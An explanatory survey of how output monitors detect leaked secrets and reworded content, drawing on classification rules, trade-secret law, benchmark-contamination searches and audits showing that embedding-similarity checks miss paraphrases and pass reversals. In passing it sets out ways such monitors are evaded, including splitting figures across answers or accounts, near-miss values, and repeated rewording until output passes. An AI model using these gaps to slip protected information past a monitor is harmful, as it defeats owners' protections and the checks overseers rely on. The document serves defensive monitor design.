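Everyone else who writes about secrets classifies derivatively. Obama defined derivative classification as putting an existing secret into a new text, whether by paraphrase, restatement or some other form, and giving that text the same markings as its source. Photocopying a secret report does not count, presumably because the copy already has the right marks. Suppose the report gives a submarine's sailing date as 3 March. An analyst who writes on 1 March that the boat leaves the day after tomorrow has written a secret sentence, even though it doesn't contain the date. Derivative classification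 therefore covers rewording that a verbatim filter misses.

Nearly all classification is derivative. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The government has not published a total since, because the agencies' data were poor.

Under the order, information is not automatically declassified when someone discloses the same facts without permission, so a monitor built on this rule could not pass an output just because its contents are already on the internet.

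### Harmless items that are secret together

The order also allows classification by compilation, which means officials may classify a collection of unclassified items, but only if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that no item reveals individually. For example, a base's canteen orders and flight times might each be harmless, but together they could show how many troops left on which night.

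The regulations also let an ordinary reviewer apply existing guidance to any combination it covers, but the reviewer must refer a combination that reveals something new to an official with original authority. A monitor could similarly block the combinations on its list and escalate any others that look suspicious.

### How a classification guide works

A reviewer could check a new document against the secret documents it draws on, as a reference-based monitor would, but the office that oversees the system prefers classification guides, which list the facts to protect. According to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report on the Energy Department by Congress's auditors at GAO, the office considers guides less open to individual interpretation and less likely to lead to errors than source documents. The department had more than 300 guides. It let staff rely on source documents only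 when no guide was available, and never for nuclear weapons data, which come under a separate law.

A guide has to "state precisely the elements of information to be protected", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations. It also gives the level of secrecy for each element, a reason, and a date or event that ends the secrecy. Where it helps, the guide lists elements that are not secret, which should reduce false alarms. If the potter's workshop wrote a guide, it might look like this:

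| Element | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firing temperature and holding time together | Secret until the workshop publishes the recipe | A rival could make the glaze |
| Either figure alone | Free | Other potters use the same figures |
| The glaze's name, colour and price | Free | They are in the catalogue |

A reviewer would use the guide roughly as follows:

1. Find the guide for the document's subject.
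2. Go through the document portion by portion and ask whether each one conveys a listed element, in any wording.
3. Mark each portion with the level in the guide. If the portions draw on several sources, list them and use the longest period of secrecy.
4. If something seems to need protection but is not in the guide, protect it for now and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

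This is a policy-based monitor with people as the judges. Developers give safety classifiers similar written rules. The guide above does not state the secret figures, so a program with only the guide would also flag invented firing schedules. A human reviewer who knows the subject can do better. The Energy Department let its roughly 4,600 derivative classifiers work only in areas where they had special expertise.

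Courts also expect companies to be specific about their trade secrets. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a software company that had described its secrets only as broad categories, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined*.

### A new formula derived from a secret

Trade-secret law covers products developed from a secret as well as rewordings of it. The leading case is about a coating that stops rubber and plastic from sticking to a mould.

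Two chemistry students founded a company called Mangren and, after eighteen months of tests, found an unusually good main ingredient for the coating. It was a highly degraded type of PTFE, the plastic used on non-stick pans, with low molecular weight and tensile strength. The technical literature described this type as unsuitable for the purpose. To protect the discovery, Mangren replaced its suppliers' labels with coded ones.

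Larry Venable, a former Mangren chemist, helped William Lerch set up a competitor. When Venable worried that Mangren would sue, Lerch laughed and said he had won an earlier trade-secret case by changing one ingredient or its proportion. Their coating contained 20% PTFE instead of Mangren's 23%, and many of the other ingredients were different. They usually used a different grade of PTFE as well, but it had the same three properties.

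In *Mangren Research and Development Corporation v. National Chemical Company, Incorporated*, a jury awarded Mangren about $253,000 in compensation and twice that amount in exemplary damages. Rovner (1996) upheld the verdict for the Seventh Circuit under Illinois law. She reasoned that the defendants could not have made their coating without the secret, so a jury could reasonably find that they had "substantially derived" it from Mangren's. She added that the law would give little protection if it did not cover modified and even new products.

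Some trade secrets consist of a combination of elements, much as information can be classified by compilation. In a dispute between Versata and Ford, the Federal Circuit confirmed in May 2026 that a defendant can be liable without knowing the exact elements of the combination (Faegre Drinker, *Federal Circuit Declines to Impose Heightened Knowledge Requirement for Combination Trade Secrets*, 2026).

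### The glaze instruction under three rules

The secret is "Hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes." The table shows how copyright, the workshop's guide and the *Mangren* rule apply to six possible outputs. The last column is based on the assumption that the model learned the schedule from the workshop's confidential files.

| Output | Copyright | Workshop's guide | Trade-secret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
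| Copied word for word | Free, as a method in a few plain words | Secret | Covered |
| 1,652 Fahrenheit for two-thirds of an hour | Free | Secret | Covered |
| Temperature in one answer, time in another | Free | Secret together | Probably covered |
| "Never hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes" | Free | Unclear | Unclear |
| 890 Celsius for forty-two minutes | Free | Free, unless the guide gives a range | Covered if it works |
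| "He fires it fairly hot, for under an hour" | Free | Free | Probably free |

The converted units are fairly easy to detect. A monitor that stores the figures can find every temperature and time in an output, convert them to Celsius and minutes, and compare them with the stored figures without using a similarity score.

The two-part answer is harder to detect because the guide allows either figure to be disclosed on its own. The monitor has to keep a record of what each user has already been told and check each new answer together with the earlier ones. A user with two accounts could still collect the figures separately. Researchers have also studied this weakness of filters mathematically.

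The workshop can cover the reversed version by adding a line to its guide, such as "any statement that gives both figures, even to deny them". This would block some harmless warnings, but probably not many.

The near miss is like Lerch's trick with the proportions. A program that looks for 900 and forty will pass 890 and forty-two, although a rival might get the same glaze from those figures. The workshop would have to test how far the figures can vary before the glaze fails, and put that range in the guide.

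A monitor also cannot tell from the text alone where the model got the information. The Illinois statute covers secrets that someone obtained improperly or under a duty of confidence, so a potter who arrives at 900 Celsius by trial and error has done nothing wrong. The court in *Mangren* knew where the formula came from because of Venable's history with the company. A monitor would need a similar record, such as whether the workshop's files were in the model's context when it answered.

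### Protecting expression and protecting information

These rules and the copyright cases treat the same material in almost opposite ways. The filtering step in Walker's abstraction-filtration-comparison procedure discards facts, ideas and efficient methods, whereas a secrecy guide lists facts and methods to protect, regardless of style. If an operator ran the copyright filter first and then looked for secrets in the remainder, the filter would already have removed the 900 Celsius and the forty minutes. A secrecy monitor would let through a word-for-word copy of the lighthouse story. An operator who needs both kinds of protection should therefore run two separate checks on the full output.

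The two kinds of rule also treat summaries differently. A more general summary is safer under copyright, but not necessarily under an information rule. Mangren's secret was a fairly general idea, that a certain type of PTFE works in a mould coating. The exact percentage hardly mattered, so a one-line summary could have revealed the secret. The glaze secret's whole value, by contrast, is in two numbers. Whoever writes the guide therefore has to decide, for each secret, how much detail someone would need to use it.

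Under either model, adding material does not excuse taking what is protected. Changes and improvements did not excuse the use of a secret in *Mangren*, and original material did not excuse the copying in *Sheldon*. A monitor should therefore measure how much of the protected item is in the output, rather than what share of the output comes from it.

Information that is generally known in an industry cannot be a trade secret, so once the recipe is common knowledge among potters, the workshop should delete it from the guide. If classified information became public, a government contractor would still have to wait for an official to declassify it before deleting it from its own guide.

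### How consistently people apply secrecy rules

Audits suggest that trained reviewers often make mistakes or disagree, although the error rate varies enormously with who measures it and what they count.

For another report titled *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), GAO auditors examined 111 recently classified documents from five Defense Department offices and questioned the classification of 29, or 26%. They often found that a document treated similar information inconsistently, or doubted that everything marked secret met the criteria. The sample was not random, so the figure does not apply to the whole department.

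The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives more recent figures. Inspectors found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents from five agencies. The most frequent error was a missing list of sources, so the figure mostly reflects paperwork mistakes rather than wrong decisions about secrecy. The inspectors also checked nine classification guides and found fault with eight. Two did not give a level for every element, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. At one agency with a satisfactory guide, none of the employees interviewed used it or knew it existed.

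The Energy Department did far better in its own inspections. Between 2000 and 2005 its inspectors reviewed more than 12,000 documents and found 20 misclassified, about one in 600. Its precise guides and its requirement that classifiers requalify every three years probably helped. But the department was checking its own work, and staff at some sites chose which documents the inspectors saw. GAO did not have the expertise to check the decisions. The gap between one in 600 and one in four is therefore partly due to how the errors were measured.

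Many of the errors involve keeping too much secret. In 2004, a senior Defense Department official estimated that half of the department's information might be overclassified, which included information classified at too high a level. In the 2024 fiscal year, the government's appeals panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full, and it declassified 20 completely and 6 in part. These were documents that people had cared enough to appeal over. Some dated from 1961 and 1991, so the original decisions may have been reasonable at the time. Agencies also disagree with one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes cases in which the State Department approved a document for release and the CIA overruled it.

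These findings suggest that past decisions are risky training data for automated review. A monitor that learns from overclassified documents will probably block too much, and a high score on a test labelled by the same reviewers would show only that it agrees with them. It would be better for at least two experts to label each test item independently, without seeing its existing marks, and to write down why they disagree. Their disagreements would show which lines of the guide are too vague.

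Designers should also check the outputs that the monitor passes. Inspectors who look only at documents marked secret can find overclassification, but they will miss secrets in unmarked documents. At Los Alamos in 2005, the Energy Department's team also read 135 new documents that staff had left unclassified. One of them, in the laboratory's technical library, contained classified information about nuclear weapons.

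Agencies have begun to automate some of this work. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that by June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for release. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes an intelligence agency that turned its classification guide into a searchable online tool, and researchers who are testing AI models on real government data. The board gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether these systems are more consistent than the people they assist.

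## Searches of large text collections for semantic duplicates

Companies that train language models also need to find reworded content, and some have measured how often their methods fail. They test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, which developers call contamination, a model may get a high score just by remembering the answers. Developers therefore search the training data for these questions and delete the ones they find.

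Searching training documents for leaked benchmark items is similar to what an output monitor does. The benchmark is the protected collection, and the training documents take the place of the outputs. The hardest leaks to find are semantic duplicates, which share the substance of another text but little of its wording.

### Near-copies and MinHash

Comparing every document with every other one would take far too long, so developers usually start with a shortcut called MinHash. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version, which the AI company used to check training examples for its Beam model:

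1. Cut each text into character 7-grams, which are overlapping runs of seven characters. The glaze instruction has 40 of them if we ignore capitals and the full stop, starting with "hold th" and "old the".
2. Summarise each set of 7-grams in a short signature. A hash function gives every 7-gram a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with other hash functions and lists the results.
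3. Retrieve likely matches with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups texts whose signatures partly agree.
4. Calculate the exact Jaccard similarity of the 7-gram sets for each retrieved pair, and accept the pair if it meets the threshold.

The signature works because every 7-gram in the two texts combined is equally likely to get the smallest number. The texts have the same smallest number only if they share that 7-gram, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity.

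For the third step, a program typically divides the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and retrieves any pair that agrees on a whole band. A pair with similarity *s* is then a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8 numbers. The probability of retrieving a pair is then 0.99 at similarity 0.9, but only 0.77 at similarity 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a recipe for multilingual training data, uses 14 bands of 8, which by the same formula raises the probability at similarity 0.8 to about 0.92.

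Reflection set the threshold at 0.95 for pairs of training examples and lowered it to 0.80 for pairs that included a benchmark example, to catch more leaks. At 0.80, the reversed glaze instruction ("Never hold the kiln...") counts as a duplicate because it shares 40 of 46 distinct 7-grams with the original. The Fahrenheit version shares none, so its similarity is zero and using more bands would not retrieve it. Reflection acknowledges that the method doesn't assess meaning and warns that it can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents.

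For an earlier stage of training, Reflection removed any document that contained at least 30% of a test question's distinct 13-token runs, regardless of the document's length. A monitor could use the same measure to handle long documents.

MinHash can even miss two copies of the same book. The Polish collection includes both clean transcriptions and machine-read scans in old spelling, and *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a transcription and a scan of the same work share too few word sequences to match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search method for collections of trillions of words, can match words with similar meanings. But it compares one word at a time and cannot match "U.S." with "United States", so it would probably also fail to match "forty minutes" with "two-thirds of an hour".

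### Searching by embedding

An embedding search has a better chance of finding the Fahrenheit version, but it also has to limit the number of comparisons. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) removed semantic duplicates from a set of 440 million captioned images in *SemDeDup*. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1.9 × 10^17 calculations, so they sorted the images' embeddings into 50,000 clusters and compared images only within each cluster, which reduced the work by a factor of tens of thousands. Where several images were more similar to each other than a set threshold, they kept one and deleted the rest.

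When applied to web text, the method removed template pages that differed only in a name or place. At a looser threshold, it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that were only similar.

SemDeDup is still in use. NVIDIA includes it in its tools for preparing training data. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied it after MinHash to the training data for a manufacturing language model, and the two steps together removed about 80% of the documents.

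A monitor needs a stricter definition of a duplicate than training-data deduplication does. Abbas and colleagues adjusted their similarity threshold by hand until the dataset reached the size they wanted, so a score above it does not mean that one text reveals or copies another. Removing an extra shoe advertisement from a training set does little harm, but a monitor that blocked every story about a lighthouse keeper would be useless to novelists.

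Clustering also misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. Many operators have only a few thousand protected items, so they can avoid this problem by comparing each output with every item directly.

*ManufactuBERT* split long documents into chunks of 512 tokens and averaged the chunks' embeddings. In a long pottery manual, that average would barely reflect one sentence about the secret firing schedule, so a monitor should compare each chunk separately.

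### Letting a language model decide

Another approach uses the embedding score only to retrieve candidates and has an LLM decide which ones are duplicates. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built an early version in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. For each test question, their program retrieved the most similar training texts and asked GPT-4 whether each one rephrased the question.

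Training a Llama 2 model on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, raised its score on the original questions from 54.8% to 85.9%.

They then tested several detectors on pairs of questions from algebra, sociology and US history. Half the pairs were rephrasings and half were random. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

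- A search for shared 10-grams scored 0 on every rephrased set. This was partly built in, because the recipe for rephrasing a question was to keep rewriting it until a check such as n-gram overlap no longer caught it.
- One embedding model scored 0.985 on sociology questions reworded in English, but 0.02 on the same questions in Chinese.
- A multilingual embedding model coped with the Chinese, but scored only 0.11 on US history questions reworded in English.
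- The LLM judge scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on every rephrased set.

But random pairs are easy to reject, so the judge's scores might have been lower on closer pairs, such as two different questions about the same battle. Yang and colleagues also found pairs of maths problems that differed only in their names and numbers, and did not settle whether these were duplicates. The workshop similarly has to decide whether a text that changes only the figures 890 Celsius and forty-two minutes counts as a duplicate.

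The judge can greatly change the result. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, looked for benchmark questions in public training sets. In one set, Tülu 3, the embedding search found apparent matches for 83% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, and the judge's review reduced this to 4.4%. The judge still confirmed matches for 75% of a security benchmark's questions in another training set, whose makers had disclosed that it included tasks from that benchmark.

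### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 training data

A drop from 83% to 4.4% is an improvement only if the judge is usually right. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's decisions with human labels and searched more text than earlier studies of this kind. They used Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data.

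The researchers count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test problem if the two share the same algorithm or logical structure, so that learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A text that explains how to sort a list of any length is therefore a duplicate of a problem about sorting five items, but not the other way round. This definition resembles a secrecy rule more than a copyright test, because it depends on whether the text reveals a method.

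The search had four stages:

1. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the data for Olmo 3's main training and all the data for its later training. This took about two days on eight H100 processors.
2. For each test problem, they ranked the texts in each of five datasets by cosine similarity and kept the top 0.1%. From these they took either the 100 closest or a random 100.
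3. A Gemini 3 Flash model judged whether each pair was a duplicate and gave its reasons.
4. A Gemini 3 Pro model checked the pairs that the first judge had flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, had none, and the highest similarity there was only about 0.4.

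The judge found a duplicate for about 76% of the CodeForces problems when it saw the 100 closest texts, but the closest text alone was a duplicate for only 28%. A monitor that sends its judge only the closest match could similarly miss many duplicates.

To audit the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem, whether in the same words or different ones. It missed more of the subset pairs, in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem, failing to recognise 30.4% of them for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category. These percentages are rough because most categories had only about twenty pairs, but they suggest that the judge undercounts duplicates.

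The judge missed subset pairs far more often than straightforward rewordings. This is worrying for a monitor because an output that contains a secret among a lot of other material is a similar case.

A language model also sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
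| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Ordinary paraphrases are a minority in both columns. A designer who tests a monitor only on paraphrases would miss the largest group, at least for programming problems.

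### How cosine similarity relates to duplication

The embedding score was an imperfect guide to which pairs the judge labelled as duplicates. Among the closest 0.1% of texts, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. At least 15% of the matches above 0.8 were therefore false, partly because texts with similar wording can score highly even when their meanings differ.

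Training experiments support distinguishing semantic duplicates from texts that are merely similar. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on artificial semantic duplicates of half the murder mysteries, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to at least 86%. When they trained it on the texts with the closest embeddings, its accuracy was between 65% and 69%. But the semantic duplicates barely helped with logic-grid puzzles.

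The standard methods for removing leaked questions caught very few of the confirmed duplicates:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
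| Code embeddings at 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined, including one for copied code | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the easier duplicates. Even allowing for that, code embeddings did surprisingly badly. They are designed to compare what programs do, but at a threshold of 0.8 they caught only one MBPP duplicate in 500.

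Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed nine published accounts of how developers removed benchmark questions from training data. All the methods the developers named compare wording. Only Google's account of Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

Two smaller models, trained on a large judge's labels, need less compute than the judge. They found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones, with a precision of about 97% for both, but they may have learned the judge's mistakes. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, and precision would be much lower where duplicates are rare.

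### Why a threshold does not carry over

Published similarity thresholds differ widely. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models already held the evidence needed to check a news claim. They had two people label 180 claims, then tried thresholds from 0 to 1. The best was about 0.6, where one embedding model agreed with the human labels on 75.6% of claims and another on 82.2%. They chose the threshold using the same 180 claims, so agreement on new ones might be lower.

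Weerawardhena and colleagues raised their similarity threshold to 0.8 because texts about computer security have similar embeddings. They suggest this is because the texts share a specialist vocabulary and embedding models are trained on too little security writing to learn finer distinctions. One pair that scored above 0.75 consisted of a question about the security risk of comparing text with "==" and a general question about "==" and "===" in JavaScript.

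Other papers use different cut-offs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), on formal mathematics, uses 0.75, chosen after a small test to balance false matches against missed ones. *DecomposeRL* (2026), on fact-checking, uses 0.70 within the training data but 0.90 between training and test data. For web pages, *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 as typical, but replaces it with weighted voting between 0.90 and 1.00 to avoid deleting too much.

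| Source | Texts | Cosine threshold | How the team chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Exam questions | 0.5 | No reason given |
| Yang and colleagues | Python problems | 0.6 or 0.9 | Adjusted for each embedding model |
| He and colleagues | Evidence about news claims | 0.6 | Best agreement with human labels |
| *DecomposeRL* | Factual claims | 0.70 or 0.90 | Lower to diversify training data, higher to preserve test data |
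| *Pythagoras-Prover* | Formal mathematics | 0.75 | Balance of errors on a small sample |
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | Security and general training data | 0.8 | Raised to reduce false matches |

The numbers are not directly comparable. The score in the work by He and colleagues is an average over several matched pieces of evidence, whereas most of the others compare two texts. Embedding models also produce similarity scores in different ranges, which is why Yang and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for another on the same Python problems.

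The right similarity threshold varies by subject, even with the same model. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra.

A threshold can also go out of date as the collection grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded about 190 million web documents and drew samples of different sizes. In larger samples, more documents had a neighbour above any fixed threshold, and in very large samples similarity rose faster than expected from the smaller ones. If an operator keeps adding protected works to a monitor's store, harmless outputs will therefore have close neighbours more often, which will raise the false-positive rate.

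An operator should choose the threshold using labelled examples of its own content and the embedding model it will use, then recheck it after changing the model or greatly enlarging the store. If a judge makes the final decision, the threshold can be fairly low, since it mainly serves to limit the judge's workload.

### What a corpus search can miss

Corpus searches find real duplicates that people and programs produced for ordinary reasons, and give a rough estimate of how common they are. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate from their sample that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. This is probably an underestimate, because the judge misses some duplicates and checks only the top 0.1% of examples.

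Many duplicates could lie below the search's cutoff. The search covered about 350 million texts for each problem, so if only one in a million of the texts below the cutoff were a duplicate, the search would have missed roughly 350 per problem. The audit of 190 pairs can't reveal these, because it tested the judge only on texts that the embedding search had already retrieved. To estimate how many duplicates the search misses, someone would have to plant known duplicates in the collection and count how many the search retrieves.

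These studies also don't measure how a monitor would perform on live outputs. Most texts in the Olmo collection were not written to evade a filter, but a user who wants the glaze recipe can keep asking the model to reword its answer until a version gets past the monitor. Yang and colleagues' rephrasing program worked in much the same way, needing only a language model and a limit on retries.

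## Controlled tests of what similarity scores measure

A corpus search finds rewordings that people and programs wrote without controlling what changed, so they differ from the original in several ways at once. A controlled test uses pairs of texts written to differ only in meaning or only in wording, so the tester knows what caused any change in the score.

Token overlap can score a contradiction of the glaze instruction higher than a paraphrase that leaks it. Putting "never" in front of "Hold the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes" reverses the meaning, but the overlap with the original is still 9/10. "Keep firing temperature steady near 1,650 Fahrenheit two thirds of an hour" gives a rival the whole recipe, but its overlap is 0 because it shares no words with the original. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the contradiction and pass the leak. Catching the leak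 would require a threshold of 0, which would block every output.

Embeddings ought to do better, but in practice they often make the same two mistakes.

### A check that passed every altered instruction

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited programs that embed two texts, compute their cosine similarity and compare it with a fixed threshold. Developers use such programs to delete duplicate documents, reuse stored answers and grade new ones. One audited program, a "drift guard" in a working system, compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60, on the assumption that a lower score means the meaning has changed.

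Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it, and the guard flagged none of them. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.9608.

A different threshold would not have helped. The best one Frias could find reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58, even when tuned on the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered texts that a check catches and the share of faithful texts that it passes, so a check that passes everything scores 0.5.

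Another measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every altered text scored above every faithful one.

| Change to the instruction | AUROC, system's own test set | AUROC, separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
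| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation has the worst reputation, but weakened obligations and changed numbers did far more damage here.

An output monitor uses the score in the opposite way, blocking any text that is too similar to a stored one. It therefore raises false alarms on the altered texts and misses the faithful rewrites, which leak the secret. The second row of the table matters most for the potter. An invented schedule of 700 Celsius for ten minutes reveals nothing, yet it would probably score closer to the secret than a thorough rewording of the real schedule.

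### Testing meaning and wording separately

Frias traces the problem to how people write. Writers usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's material, a typical reversal had a token overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. In a test set written in this natural way, a low score could therefore reflect either a change of meaning or a change of words.

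The remedy is a 2 × 2 design. Each original sentence, or anchor, gets four variants, which cover every combination of same or different meaning and close or distant wording. For the glaze instruction they might look like this, with the token overlap in brackets:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | Keep the kiln at 900 Celsius for forty minutes. (0.80) | Hold the kiln below 900 Celsius for forty minutes. (0.80) |
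| Distant wording | Keep firing temperature steady near 1,650 Fahrenheit two thirds of an hour. (0) | Keep firing temperature under 1,650 Fahrenheit two thirds of an hour. (0) |

Cells in the same row have the same overlap in wording, so any difference in their scores should come from the meaning. Cells in the same column have the same meaning, so the difference comes from the wording. The natural test compares only the top-right cell with the bottom-left one.

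Frias's corpus has 80 pairs, built from ten anchors for each of two tasks. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are really distinct, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction still contains its constraint. Frias balanced the overlaps before running any embedding model, then tested nine configurations of seven models.

- All nine configurations separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.
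- When Frias compared close reversals with distant restatements, as a natural test would, the AUROC for meaning was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04.
- With the overlap held constant, the AUROC for meaning on the same 18 combinations ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration in the audited system scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is about chance.

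The two strongest models did even better at telling a paraphrase from a complete reversal when both had an overlap of about 0.72, which is the comparison that matters most to such a check. Their AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90, so they scored the paraphrase higher roughly eight or nine times out of ten. On the natural test, the same models had appeared to get meaning backwards.

Word overlap misled Frias too. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases, and for a while this was a headline result. But the reversals shared far more words with their anchors than the restatements did. Once Frias matched the overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

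PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs with scrambled words, showed that models wrongly classify sentences with high word overlap as paraphrases until they are trained on such pairs. But PAWS has no paraphrases with low word overlap, which are the leaks a monitor is most likely to miss.

### Thresholds and repairs that did not carry over

Even a good model needs a different threshold for each kind of pair. The best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264). Frias also tested five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that were found in published software or recommended by vendors, on every configuration and both tasks. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700 (median 0.525).

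Two popular tools showed this problem at their default settings. An answer grader in LlamaIndex accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. A LangChain filter that removes redundant documents dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. None of the four software test suites Frias examined included a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem.

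Frias then tried three repairs and checked them on held-out text, meaning text that had played no part in building or tuning them.

| Repair | Score on the system's own test set | Score on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to one of the best embedding models | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine similarity with token overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to detect contradiction | 0.831 | 0.533 |

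Frias had predicted that the combined rule would pass. It failed because wording and meaning were related differently in the new text. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set, which the rule was fitted to, but 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested the rule only on its own examples would have deployed it without knowing that it could perform close to chance on other text.

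Frias's audit used only ten pairs in each cell of the design, relied on one annotator for the labels, and examined only one deployed system from end to end. A single language model generated the corpora, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions, and the "separate author" of the held-out text was an isolated session with a language model rather than another person. The guard missed all 56 changes, which is a clear enough result for that guard, but the rankings of individual models are much less certain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the model with the AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

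### Negation, swapped roles and other small edits

Larger tests support the main finding. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate about 13,000 altered sentences. The program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part, and turns the graph back into a sentence. They then tested whether each of 29 embedding models gave the altered sentence a lower similarity score than a true paraphrase, and counted an error when it did not.

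| Change | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | "A small snake" becomes "a big snake" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "You need to" becomes "you don't need to" | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake" | 20.8% |
| Detail deleted | "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "the snake bites" | 10.3% |
| More general term | "Penguins can't fly" becomes "birds can't fly" | 8.7% |

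Swapped roles are a particular problem when comparing plots. A story in which the widow forges letters from the lighthouse keeper has the same characters and props as the original but a different sequence of events.

The low error rate for general terms may not apply to most summaries, because the test hardly covered them. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that a separate model confidently judged to contradict the original, but most summaries use more general terms without contradicting the original.

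The results also depended heavily on how much wording the true paraphrases shared with the originals. On paraphrases from PAWS, which had an average word similarity of 0.9, 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.9 on a measure that combines AUROC with the share of correct comparisons. On paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which had an average word similarity of 0.4, the best model scored 0.80 and 18 models scored below 0.6. LaBSE, a multilingual model, had the highest score on the PAWS set, 0.97, but scored 0.54 on the ChatGPT set.

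General rankings predict this poorly. The models' ranking agreed only moderately with their ranking on MTEB, the standard embedding benchmark (rank correlation 0.54). The audited drift guard used a shortened version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which ranked in the upper half of Li and colleagues' list. Frias found that even the full-length version performed at about chance.

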